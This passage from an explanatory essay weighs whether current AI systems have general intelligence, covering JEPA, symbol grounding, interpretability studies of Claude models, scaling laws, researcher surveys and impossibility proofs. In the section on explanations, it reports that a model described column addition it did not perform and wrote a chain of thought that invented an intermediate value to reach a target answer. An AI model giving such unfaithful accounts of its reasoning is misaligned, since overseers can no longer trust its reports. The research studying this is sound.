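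If both encoders gave the same vector for every clip, the predictor would always be right, but the system would have learned nothing. A common solution is to train only the first encoder directly and make the second a slowly changing average of the first encoder's earlier versions, which in practice helps prevent this collapse.

To control a robot, developers also give the predictor a proposed action. The robot receives a picture of the goal, which the encoder turns into vectors. Software then tries many sequences of actions in the predictor, picks the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and has the robot carry out the first action in that sequence before planning again. Transformer reports that a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move particular objects on command without having seen those objects before. This is evidence that the representations apply to new objects,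 but planning by simulation still works mainly for short, specific tasks like this one. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, hopes to extend it to long plans and non-physical domains.

JEPA stays fairly close to current architectures. Meta's versions use transformers as encoders and predictors, and differ from a language model mainly in the loss function. Because JEPA discards details, it may lose some that turn out to matter. The Othello networks represented only as much of the board as their training rewarded, and a JEPA could likewise represent only the features of a room that its training rewards.

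### Connecting words to things

A model could represent how words relate to each other without connecting any of them to the world. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more characters, never to a meaning. Somebody who already spoke English might eventually decipher it, as people have deciphered ancient languages, but only by connecting the characters to words they already understood. Harnad thought it was impossible to learn a first language this way.

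Harnad's solution was to connect only some basic symbols directly to things through the senses, and define the rest in terms of those. A system might learn to recognise horses and stripes by seeing examples. If it were then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

Training on images as well as text is a natural reply to Harnad. In a typical multimodal model, an encoder turns parts of a picture into vectors, which pass through the same layers as the vectors for words. The model can then apply the word "bike" to bikes it has never seen, which is much of what Harnad asked for. If the worry is only that words lack a connection to things, this ability answers much of it, and a robot that can ride or repair a bike answers more. Searle had already rejected a similar reply about robots, because he thought a camera would only send the man in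 the room more symbols he didn't understand. But his objection is about whether a program can understand anything at all, not only whether its words are connected to things.

Text alone may also provide more grounding than Harnad expected. People blind from birth can learn a lot about how colours relate to each other from what others say, although they have other senses to build on. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who found that larger language models could connect words such as "north" to positions on a grid and apply those words to new layouts. A grid described in text is very different from a real street, but the finding shows that a model can learn the structure of space from words.

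### Answering "what if" questions

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues set a lower bar for having a world model in a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, which argues that current AI already has general intelligence. According to a passage quoted in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a system only needs to be able to predict how things would turn out in different circumstances. A model that can predict that a glass would probably break if dropped on tiles but not on a pillow has a world model of glasses in this sense, however it reaches the answer. The philosopher Ali Hasan objects that this conflicts with Searle's Chinese Room argument, which the passage doesn't address.

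Block's machine would also meet the criterion, because its programmers could store sensible answers to every "what if" question a judge might ask. The criterion is therefore too weak for anyone who thinks a world model must be something inside the system that it uses to work out answers.

The criterion is quite demanding in another way. A detour amounts to a "what if" question about a closed street. The shortest-route model in Manhattan gave nearly perfect ordinary directions but usually failed when it had to take several detours. Anyone applying the criterion needs to say how many such questions a system must answer and how far they may depart from familiar situations. Most people can say what would happen if they dropped a glass, but many would struggle to say how a planet would move if gravity weakened more slowly with distance.

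## What inspection of trained models shows

Researchers can record every number a language model computes in a forward pass, change some of them and run the remaining layers again. Nobody can do this to a person's brain in nearly as much detail. Researchers therefore don't have to infer a model's processing from its answers alone, but working out what the numbers mean is hard.

### Reading a vector and changing it

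An activation is the vector that a model holds at one position after one layer. To train a probe for spiders, you could write a few hundred sentences that hint at spiders and a few hundred that hint at other animals, record the activation at the end of each, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. If the classifier also works on new sentences, the activations contain information about spiders.

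A model may not use the information that a probe can read from it, just as tyre noise can reveal a car's speed even though quieter tyres wouldn't slow the car down. Researchers therefore also replace the representation and check whether the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude models process the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". They first had to find how the models represent "spider", which the prompt implies but doesn't name. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. They measured how a tiny change in an activation alters the model's final-layer vectors at that position and later ones, averaged this over 1,000 prompts, and converted the result into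 effects on each token's score. The direction for "spider" is the change that, on average, most raises that token's score at the same position or later in the text.

In a simplified example of the replacement, an activation has only three numbers, (5, 1, 2). The first is the strength of "spider", the second is the strength of "ant", and the third stands for everything else. The researchers run the prompt, read off the two strengths, and swap them, which gives (1, 5, 2). They put the new vector back, do the same at every position, and let the later layers finish the computation. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the directions for "spider" and "ant" overlap, so software has to solve for the strengths. The swap still changes nothing outside those two directions.

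The word "spider" showed up in the model's middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the model's top answer from 8 to 6, the number of legs on an ant.

Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly, to test whether the animal swap worked only because the "spider" direction contains a little of "8". The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than the answer swap, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. They repeated the experiment on 50 two-step questions, each time choosing a random replacement from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

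### Readable but unused

In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never named the language. "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted it. The results were much the same across eight passages.

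A probe would have found a representation of "Spanish" in all four tasks, and someone relying on the probe would have concluded that the model used that representation each time. But in two of the tasks, the model must have used some other representation of the language.

Gurnee and colleagues also built probes, without using the lens, for the unspoken step in 90 two-step questions. They split each probe into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. The wordlike part made up only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it gave the matching answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainder. When they held the wordlike part fixed, swapping the remainder gave the matching answer in only 6%. Most of what the probes picked up therefore had very little effect on the answer.

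### Tracing two steps and a planned rhyme

A swap can only test a step that somebody already suspects. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with less need to guess them in advance. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, made of 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. To graph the computation for each prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. The graph describes the substitute, so they then suppressed or added features in the original model to check whether it behaved as the graph implied.

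On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model's features for Dallas activated its features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model output other state capitals when the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, and "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with California ones. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have computed the answer in two steps and used a shortcut at the same time.

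More surprisingly, Claude 3.5 Haiku can choose a rhyme before it starts a line of poetry, even though it writes one token at a time and could wait until the end of the line to look for one. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", it wrote a second that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Suppressing "rabbit" there made the model write a different line that led naturally to "habit". When Lindsey and colleagues inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the features they identified didn't capture every plan.

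These models also use the same parts across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for "small" with English-derived features for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Translations of the same text shared more middle-layer features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model.

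The newer work found longer chains. Opus 4.5 answered "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" without writing out any steps, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 ranked highest in successively later layers. A single forward pass can evidently perform several dependent steps.

### A shared workspace

Gurnee and colleagues connected their findings to global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s to explain conscious thought. In the theory, many specialised processors in the brain work in parallel and mostly in isolation, for example on recognising faces or keeping your balance. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which makes it available to all the other processors. You can then talk about it, hold it in mind or use it in an unfamiliar task. The theory also describes a way to apply the same piece of knowledge to any problem,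 which a general intelligence presumably has to do. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, argue that the features theorists look for as signs of consciousness overlap closely with those that general intelligence needs, although the two are separate in principle.

The candidate workspace is the part of each activation that a few word directions can express. Gurnee and colleagues tested, mainly in Sonnet 4.5, whether it does five things a workspace should do and has three structural features of a workspace.

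| Expected of a workspace | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The system can report its contents | Swap the item the model has just thought of, such as a sport | The new item was among the top five outputs in 88% of trials |
| The system can call them up on purpose | Ask it to think about citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence | "Orange" topped the readout in several layers |
| Reasoning depends on them | Swap the unspoken step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed to match in 70% of trials |
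| Many processes can use them | Swap one item for another, such as France for China, in 16 kinds of question | The new item's answer came top in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a double-strength swap |
| Routine work can do without them | Remove the ten strongest word directions at each position | Two-step reasoning fell to near zero, but tasks such as judging sentiment hardly suffered |
| They occupy only some stages | Compare readouts layer by layer | Meaningful content ran from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model |
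| Capacity is limited | Read lists of unrelated words | About six of the words were present at a time |
| The structure favours broadcasting | Measure how much the next feed-forward network amplifies each direction | Up to about ten times as much as random directions |

Removing the word directions hurt the model's school arithmetic much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold the intermediate results that the word directions would otherwise hold.

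The researchers don't claim that the model has every feature described by global workspace theory. They found no clearly separate processors that compete for entry to the workspace. The brain's workspace also sustains itself through loops of activity, whereas a transformer's forward pass runs only one way. In their contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, call the finding a landmark but say that "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace, still needs a full demonstration. Later analyses partly demonstrated it. When the researchers blended the input vectors for two countries, early layers tracked the proportions of the blend, while layers from about 38% of the way through settled on one country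 or the other.

Neel Nanda, who leads work on interpreting language models at Google DeepMind, reports in the same commentary that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, whose weights are public, unlike Claude's. He is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate steps, though he is not convinced of every detail and takes no strong view on the comparison with the brain. Of these points, the working memory matters most to the question of general intelligence, whatever we call it.

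### Adding with partial rules

To add 36 and 59, most people learn to add the 6 and the 9, write down 5, carry 1, and add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku instead combined the results of two calculations. One group of features estimated the total as somewhere near 92. Another computed only the last digit, which must be 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together these gave 95.

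Two such crude rules, one estimating the total and the other giving its last digit, can produce an exact answer because any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in a given digit. If the estimate is between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95. If the estimate is instead between 98 and 107, the same last digit gives 105. A system like this should therefore tend to make errors of exactly ten, which would be odd for a machine that used the method taught in school.

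Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about several open models, including Llama 3, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found a fairly small set of neurons that each recognised a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers lying within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fit it. No single neuron did the sum, but together they explained most of the models' accuracy. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", as distinct from a general algorithm or a memorised table of answers.

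The individual rules can be surprisingly general, though. The Claude feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. In one citation, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out, without being asked to add anything. The journal began in 1960, so the year is the volume number plus 1959, which is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction became 1998.

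### Explanations that don't match the method

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95, its reply described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Their attribution graph of the calculation showed no sign of these steps. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add through a separate process that it was never required to describe.

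A chain of thought can be unreliable in the same way. In another of their examples, the model worked backwards from a target answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it, although the written steps appeared to have produced the answer. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence about the process behind a particular answer. In other cases, such as when a model tracks the owner of a bike through a dozen sales, later lines may really depend on earlier ones.

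People also misreport their own thinking. Dehaene and Naccache point out that human introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thought, and that people often invent reasons for choices whose real causes they can't observe. If you instantly recognise a friend's voice on the phone, you probably can't say how. So a system can have general intelligence and still give a wrong account of its fast processes. The model's account of column addition also described a correct method, which it could probably follow if it wrote out the steps.

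### The same picture from two different networks

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues argued in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that networks can produce perfect outputs even when their internal parts are badly organised. They compared small networks that each drew a single image, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which images to breed from in each generation, with no fixed target. The others learned to draw the same images through ordinary training. In the evolved skull network, changing one weight could open and close the mouth, whereas changing a weight in the trained network tended to distort several parts of the picture at once.

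Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network represents one regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because each piece affects things that should be independent. They worry that large models have the same defect and that it limits how well those models generalise, create and keep learning.

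A network that draws only one skull gains little from a general representation of mouths, because it never has to draw another mouth. A language model is trained on millions of sentences that mention France, on subjects such as food, football and wars, which should favour a representation of France that it can reuse. In the France experiment, the same swap changed the capital, the language and the continent to China's. This is some evidence that the model has such a representation, since the result would be very unlikely if it stored each fact about France separately.

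But the swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials overall. They worked best with countries and poorly with number words. Gurnee and colleagues think either that the models handle small numbers outside the workspace or that they represent them in a form the lens doesn't detect. The first explanation would fit the bag-of-heuristics account. For now, it seems most likely that large models have well-organised representations of some things and fragmented representations of others, but nobody has measured the proportions.

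### Whether partial rules are a failure of intelligence

People often use partial rules. To add 36 and 59 in your head, you might round 59 up to 60, then subtract 1 from the total. You also know from memory that 6 plus 9 is 15. It therefore seems fair to judge a model's arithmetic by the same standards as a person's, as Griffiths and colleagues did with compositionality.

The more important questions are how far the rules apply and what the system does beyond that point. The school method works for numbers of any length because it repeats the same step, but rules about two-digit sums don't cover fifty-digit ones. A person who relies on shortcuts can recognise that a sum is too hard for them and work it out on paper. If a model does the same by writing out the columns, its shortcuts are no more of a defect than ours. If it guesses confidently instead, the shortcuts are a problem, because it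 doesn't detect that they no longer apply.

By this standard, a model found to use partial rules may still be intelligent. Once researchers know the rules, they can test the model with sums just outside the range those rules cover.

### How much the methods miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Because the published cases are the successes, they show that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes reasons in two steps or plans a rhyme, but not how often it does so.

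The graphs also depend on a substitute model that doesn't exactly reproduce the original. For each prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" to make up the difference, and nobody can interpret these nodes. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, so the graphs can't explain why the model attended to some words and not others. In the French version of the opposites task, one crucial step seems to have worked by changing those patterns, which the method couldn't detect.

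The Jacobian lens is limited in a different way. It detects only single tokens, so it always describes the model's working memory as a collection of words. An idea that no single token names may appear in pieces or not at all, and readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The part of the activations that the lens can express as words never accounted for more than 10% of their variation. Much of the rest may be grammar and bookkeeping, but some of it could be reasoning in a form that the lens can't read.

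A list of words also leaves out how the words relate to each other. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show whether the model represents the spider as having eight legs, so the lens can't settle the dispute about systematicity.

Better tools should reduce these gaps, but some of the disagreement is about how to interpret what the tools reveal. Griffiths and colleagues note that researchers also need a philosophical account of when one kind of system counts as implementing another. Two people could agree on every feature and link in the graph for 36 + 59 and still disagree about whether combining an estimate with a last digit counts as adding.

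## Whether more scale and training could supply what is missing

A model that adds using rules that work only for small numbers might, if it were larger or trained more, learn a method that works for numbers of any size. Some researchers expect more scale and training to close most of the gaps in current systems. Others think a different design is necessary, and a few claim to have proved that no machine could learn from data to behave as people do.

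### Scaling laws

The case for continuing with current designs starts from a regularity that Jared Kaplan and colleagues described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a language model's loss on new text falls predictably as the model grows. If the model has enough data and training time, the loss is roughly

L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights, leaving out those that turn tokens into vectors. This is a power law, so multiplying N by ten always multiplies the loss by the same factor, in this case 0.84. The formula gives a loss of about 2.38 for a model with 1 billion weights, 1.99 for 10 billion and 1.67 for 100 billion. A model with these losses would typically give the right token a probability of 9%, 14% and 19%. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights.

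Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of training data and computing power. Later versions add a constant, because even a perfect model couldn't predict text exactly. Developers can use these laws to estimate how well a very large model will predict text before paying to train it.

### What a falling loss leaves open

A lower loss doesn't show that a model has acquired any particular process. An n-gram model, for example, counts how often each word follows each run of, say, four words in its training text. More text lowers its loss, but Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, points out that such a model can never add two arbitrary whole numbers. Most of the numbers' digits may lie outside the few words it uses to predict the next one.

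The loss is also an average over all tokens, so it may barely change when a model gains a rare ability. Suppose one token in 100,000 depends on tracking who owns something through ten sales. If a model learns to do this, its loss on those tokens might fall from 3 to 0.1, but its average loss would fall by only about 0.00003. Slightly better guesses about common words could lower the average much more. Good prediction can hide a gap even in a single domain, as it did in the models that gave nearly perfect taxi directions without a coherent map of Manhattan.

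A very low loss rules out some shortcuts. To predict the total at the bottom of a new invoice, a model has to add up the items somehow. If it can do this for invoices of any length, it has presumably learned something close to addition. But scaling laws predict only the average loss, not when a model will learn to do this.

### Sutton's bitter lesson and reinforcement learning

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a broader reason to rely on scale. He argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge. Building in expert knowledge often helps in the short run, because researchers have a fixed amount of computing power during a typical project. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a slightly longer period the general methods do better.

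Sutton's essay also argues that the contents of minds are too complex to build in by hand, so researchers should give a system ways to discover things such as space, objects and symmetry instead of programming in their own ideas about them. By this reasoning, a transformer does not need built-in variable binding if training can produce it. Li and Webb's experiments support this for simple patterns, since more varied data produced binding with very little help from the architecture.

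Developers also use computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at reasoning problems instead of from predicting more text. This works only if some attempts succeed. A thousand attempts should yield about ten successes if the model solves the problem once in every 100 attempts, but almost certainly none if it solves it once in a billion. According to R&D World, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman says that better pre-training speeds up this later stage because the model has fewer mistakes to make.

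The method has produced some impressive results. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem about sets of numbers, and the main idea came from the model. The article also reports that some newer models do worse than older ones on a new test, so progress in one kind of reasoning doesn't guarantee progress in others.

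### The trend to late 2026

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 142.3 for o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, in December 2024. Epoch's page on GPT-6 Astra lists 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for Astra in September 2026. The best score therefore rose by 16.5 points in the 21 months before o1 and by 24.7 in the 21 months after it.

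This is strong evidence that progress on benchmarks hasn't stalled. It is weaker evidence that scale alone produced the gains, because developers also changed their training methods, their data and the software around the models over the same period. An index made from test scores also can't show which internal processes produced them.

More training is also more likely to help with some gaps than others. For instance, practice at long procedures could make a chain of thought more reliable, but no amount of pre-training will let a model store new facts in its weights if they are fixed after release.

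### Why some researchers want a new design

Yann LeCun said before he left Meta in 2025 that scaling language models would not be enough for human-level AI. He argues that an intelligent system needs to predict the consequences of its actions in abstract terms and learn from what actually happens. *Transformer* gives the example of an office worker who has to launch a product in a new market and breaks this goal into steps, then into smaller ones. Advocates of world models suspect that language models are unreliable at such tasks because they lack a good model of cause and effect. Guerzhoy classifies LeCun's argument as one about learnability, because a large enough network could in principle represent a world model. If Guerzhoy is right, it is less clear that a different architecture is necessary, because varied training data improved the world models of small networks.

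Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling" and thinks the field now needs new research ideas. His main reason, he told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview, is that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers by practising for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who does well after only 100 hours will probably have the better career. He expected 100 times more scale to make a difference, but not to transform what models can do. Astra learned unfamiliar games efficiently, which is some evidence against his view, though its training may have included similar games.

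The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on. He also thinks the mind has parts that work in different ways, whereas a language model uses attention and sequence prediction for everything. R&D World reports that he favours hybrid systems and specialised ones such as AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of molecules. The failures he describes are real, but a uniform architecture doesn't have to produce uniform processing. In Llama3-70B, for instance, training gave different attention heads different jobs in handling abstract patterns.

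Sutton has become a critic of language models. He told Patel in September 2025 that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He also argued that they have no real goal, so they cannot learn from experience that an action was a mistake. He thinks systems should learn continually from the results of their own actions, and that models which depend on human text may turn out to be another case of the bitter lesson. His 2019 essay defended general methods of search and learning, which is compatible with rejecting language models, although R&D World describes his criticism as a change of mind. The criticism applies better to pre-training than to reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a model has a goal and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Even there, learning normally stops when the developer releases the model.

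Guerzhoy sorted sceptical arguments by whether they claim that human-level language is impossible to compute, too slow to compute, impossible to learn from a feasible amount of data, beyond what a language model can represent, or not a matter of computation at all. Many turned out to be claims about learning, though they first appeared stronger. Such claims may be true, but they need evidence from training experiments, because an argument about what the architecture can represent won't settle them.

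### What surveys of researchers found

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) included a survey of 475 respondents in its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder, 67% of respondents worked in universities and 53% were in North America. Van der Weij, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that 19% came from companies.

Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76% of surveyed AI researchers thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to artificial general intelligence. The question covered all current approaches, not only language models. In response to another question, 60% said that at least half of the methods needed for human-like thinking would have to be symbolic. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical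 about language models achieving AGI*, the society's panel of 24 researchers identified several gaps, including long-term planning, continual learning and structured memory for past events.

The 76% is a useful record of opinion, but it probably doesn't represent all 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* says only 36% of them answered the questions on that topic. The wording is also ambiguous, because a respondent who thought language models needed better memory could count this as scaling up a current approach or as a new one.

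The survey is also old for this field. Nearly all the progress on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for example, came after it was published. Researchers might answer differently now, though that progress doesn't show that the majority was wrong about general intelligence.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Optimists have been making similar forecasts for a long time. In 1957, Herbert Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that in the "visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, 2024). Computers didn't come close for decades. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that an AI smarter than any one human would exist by around the end of 2025. GPT-5 scored only 57 out of 100 on the profile of ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues published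 in October 2025.

In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave GPT-2 the prompt "Three plus five equals" and got wrong answers. They argued that this problem was beyond any model trained purely on text. Guerzhoy notes that GPT-3's success at such sums the same year contradicted them. That success invalidates their example, but it doesn't refute their underlying idea that text alone can't teach a model what words refer to.

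Marcus's record is mixed. He predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming, and many users were disappointed when it came out in August 2025. But progress continued on Epoch's index, which rose by almost eight points between o1 and GPT-5 and by 17 more in the following 13 months. He also argued in 2022 that scaling would not solve the "core problems" of AI. This is harder to check, because people disagree about what the core problems are and whether training models to reason counts as scaling. Brockman's claim in 2026 that OpenAI was 70 to 80% of the way to general intelligence is just as hard to check, since he gave no way to measure the distance. He also expected it to arrive within the next couple of years, which is easier to check because it has a deadline.

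### A proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that nobody can build a human-like mind by machine learning in a realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can use any learning method, present or future. She has perfect data and can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution of situations and human responses to them. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program within a given length that responds as people might.

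The standard for success is very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, 20 of which would be human-like in any given situation. A program that chose at random would be right 2% of the time. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to do better than this by a "non-negligible" amount. If a situation takes n bits to describe, that means at least 1/n^d for some fixed number d, once n is large enough. With n = 100 and d = 2, being right 2.01% of the time would be enough. The method doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of finding one is also non-negligible.

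The proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive strings of n bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either an efficient program below a certain size gets every label right, or no program below that size does noticeably better than guessing. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable, meaning that if standard conjectures about computation are right, no method can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

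Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. You could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method on the samples many times, test the resulting programs on new samples, and keep the best one. That program should do noticeably better than guessing if a perfect program exists, but it can't if none exists. You could therefore quickly tell from its score which case you were in. This contradicts Hirahara's result, so Dr. Ingenia can't have such a method.

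Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that behaves differently from people in an enormous number of situations. They argue that impressive conversations with current models don't contradict this, because stricter tests keep revealing differences between the models and people.

### What the proof assumes about human behaviour

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every distribution that a computer could efficiently sample. But Dr. Ingenia, the hypothetical engineer in the argument, only has to learn from the distribution of human behaviour, and the proof uses no facts about people.

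Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour with labels for photographs in the ImageNet collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that no fast method can learn to label these photographs, but neural networks have done so since 2012. It would even imply that no fast method can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow a grammar. By contrast, if a cryptographic function produced every label, no practical method could learn the pattern. The proof works only if human behaviour is similarly hard to learn, but it gives no reason to think so. A learner can also have inductive biases that suit the subject, as some image networks do. Children learn to behave like the people around them, presumably because human behaviour suits the biases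 they start with.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm with pen and paper, so some human behaviour must be very hard to learn. Guerzhoy replies that learning may be easier if the data include the written steps. Without those steps, the task may be unreasonable. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person had encrypted with a secret random key, but failing to do so has little to do with intelligence.

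Van Rooij and colleagues' result doesn't set a lower limit on the difficulty of a real engineer's task. They say the real task must be harder because they made Dr. Ingenia's easier, and they did give her perfect data and a low standard for success. But they also made her task harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar point about complexity theory, which mostly concerns fully general solutions to problems as they grow without limit.

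The same reply weakens an older argument by Jerry Fodor. He argued in 2000 that human thought requires working out which beliefs are relevant to a new situation, a version of what philosophers call the frame problem. Solving this problem exactly is intractable in general. But Guerzhoy notes that nobody claims people always solve it exactly, so a machine with human-level intelligence wouldn't have to either.

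Guerzhoy also appeals to evolution, arguing that if physical processes could not produce human-level language in a feasible amount of time, our own existence would be an extraordinary accident, unless the usual conjectures about computation are false. This is a reasonable reply to someone who thinks that producing intelligence by any method is intractable. It is less effective against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is only about learning from a record of human behaviour, and evolution didn't learn that way.

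None of this proves that machine learning will succeed. Guerzhoy says that nobody has shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, but that he hasn't shown it to be learnable either.

### What universality shows

Some people argue that machines must be able to match human intelligence because, according to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer could simulate any finite physical process. If the brain is such a process, some program would behave exactly as it does. The universal approximation theorems are related results about neural networks. According to one version, a network with a single hidden layer can match any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as you like, if it has enough hidden units.

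These universality results concern expressivity. They imply that suitable programs or weights exist, which answers the claim that a computer could never do what a brain does. They don't show that training will find those programs or weights, and the network might need far more units than anyone could build.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible, because people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They particularly emphasise non-ergodic environments, which are roughly those where even a very long record of the past is not a reliable guide to how often events will happen in the future.

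They seem to confuse reproducing a system with matching its abilities. A weather model can't forecast a particular thunderstorm a month ahead, but it can generate realistic thunderstorms. Likewise, a machine can say something sensible without predicting what you will say next. People also manage to act in non-ergodic environments without accurately predicting everything that might happen.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

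The philosopher John Lucas (in 1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (in books from 1989 and 1994) used a theorem by Kurt Gödel to argue that no computer can match human mathematical insight. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) still cites their work as a serious challenge to the view that the mind is a computer.

Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. For any consistent system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel constructed a sentence G that means, in effect, "F cannot prove this sentence". If F proved G, it would prove something false about its own proofs, which a consistent system of this kind can't do. So F can't prove G, which means that G is true.

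Lucas and Penrose apply this to people. Suppose all your mathematical reasoning consisted of following the rules of some system F. You could go through Gödel's argument and see that the sentence G is true, but F can't prove G, so your reasoning can't consist only of following F's rules. The same argument would work for any other system, so they conclude that no computer program could capture your reasoning.

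The standard reply is that you can't see that G is true unless you know that F is consistent. Gödel's argument shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, and F can normally prove that conditional too. To go further than F, you would have to know that your own reasoning never leads to a contradiction, and people have little reason to be confident of that. In 1902, Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in axioms that Gottlob Frege, an exceptionally careful logician, had presented as the foundation of arithmetic.

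You might also be unable to tell which system describes your reasoning. If it had billions of rules, you could follow Gödel's argument in general without being able to write down your own G, let alone check that the system was consistent.

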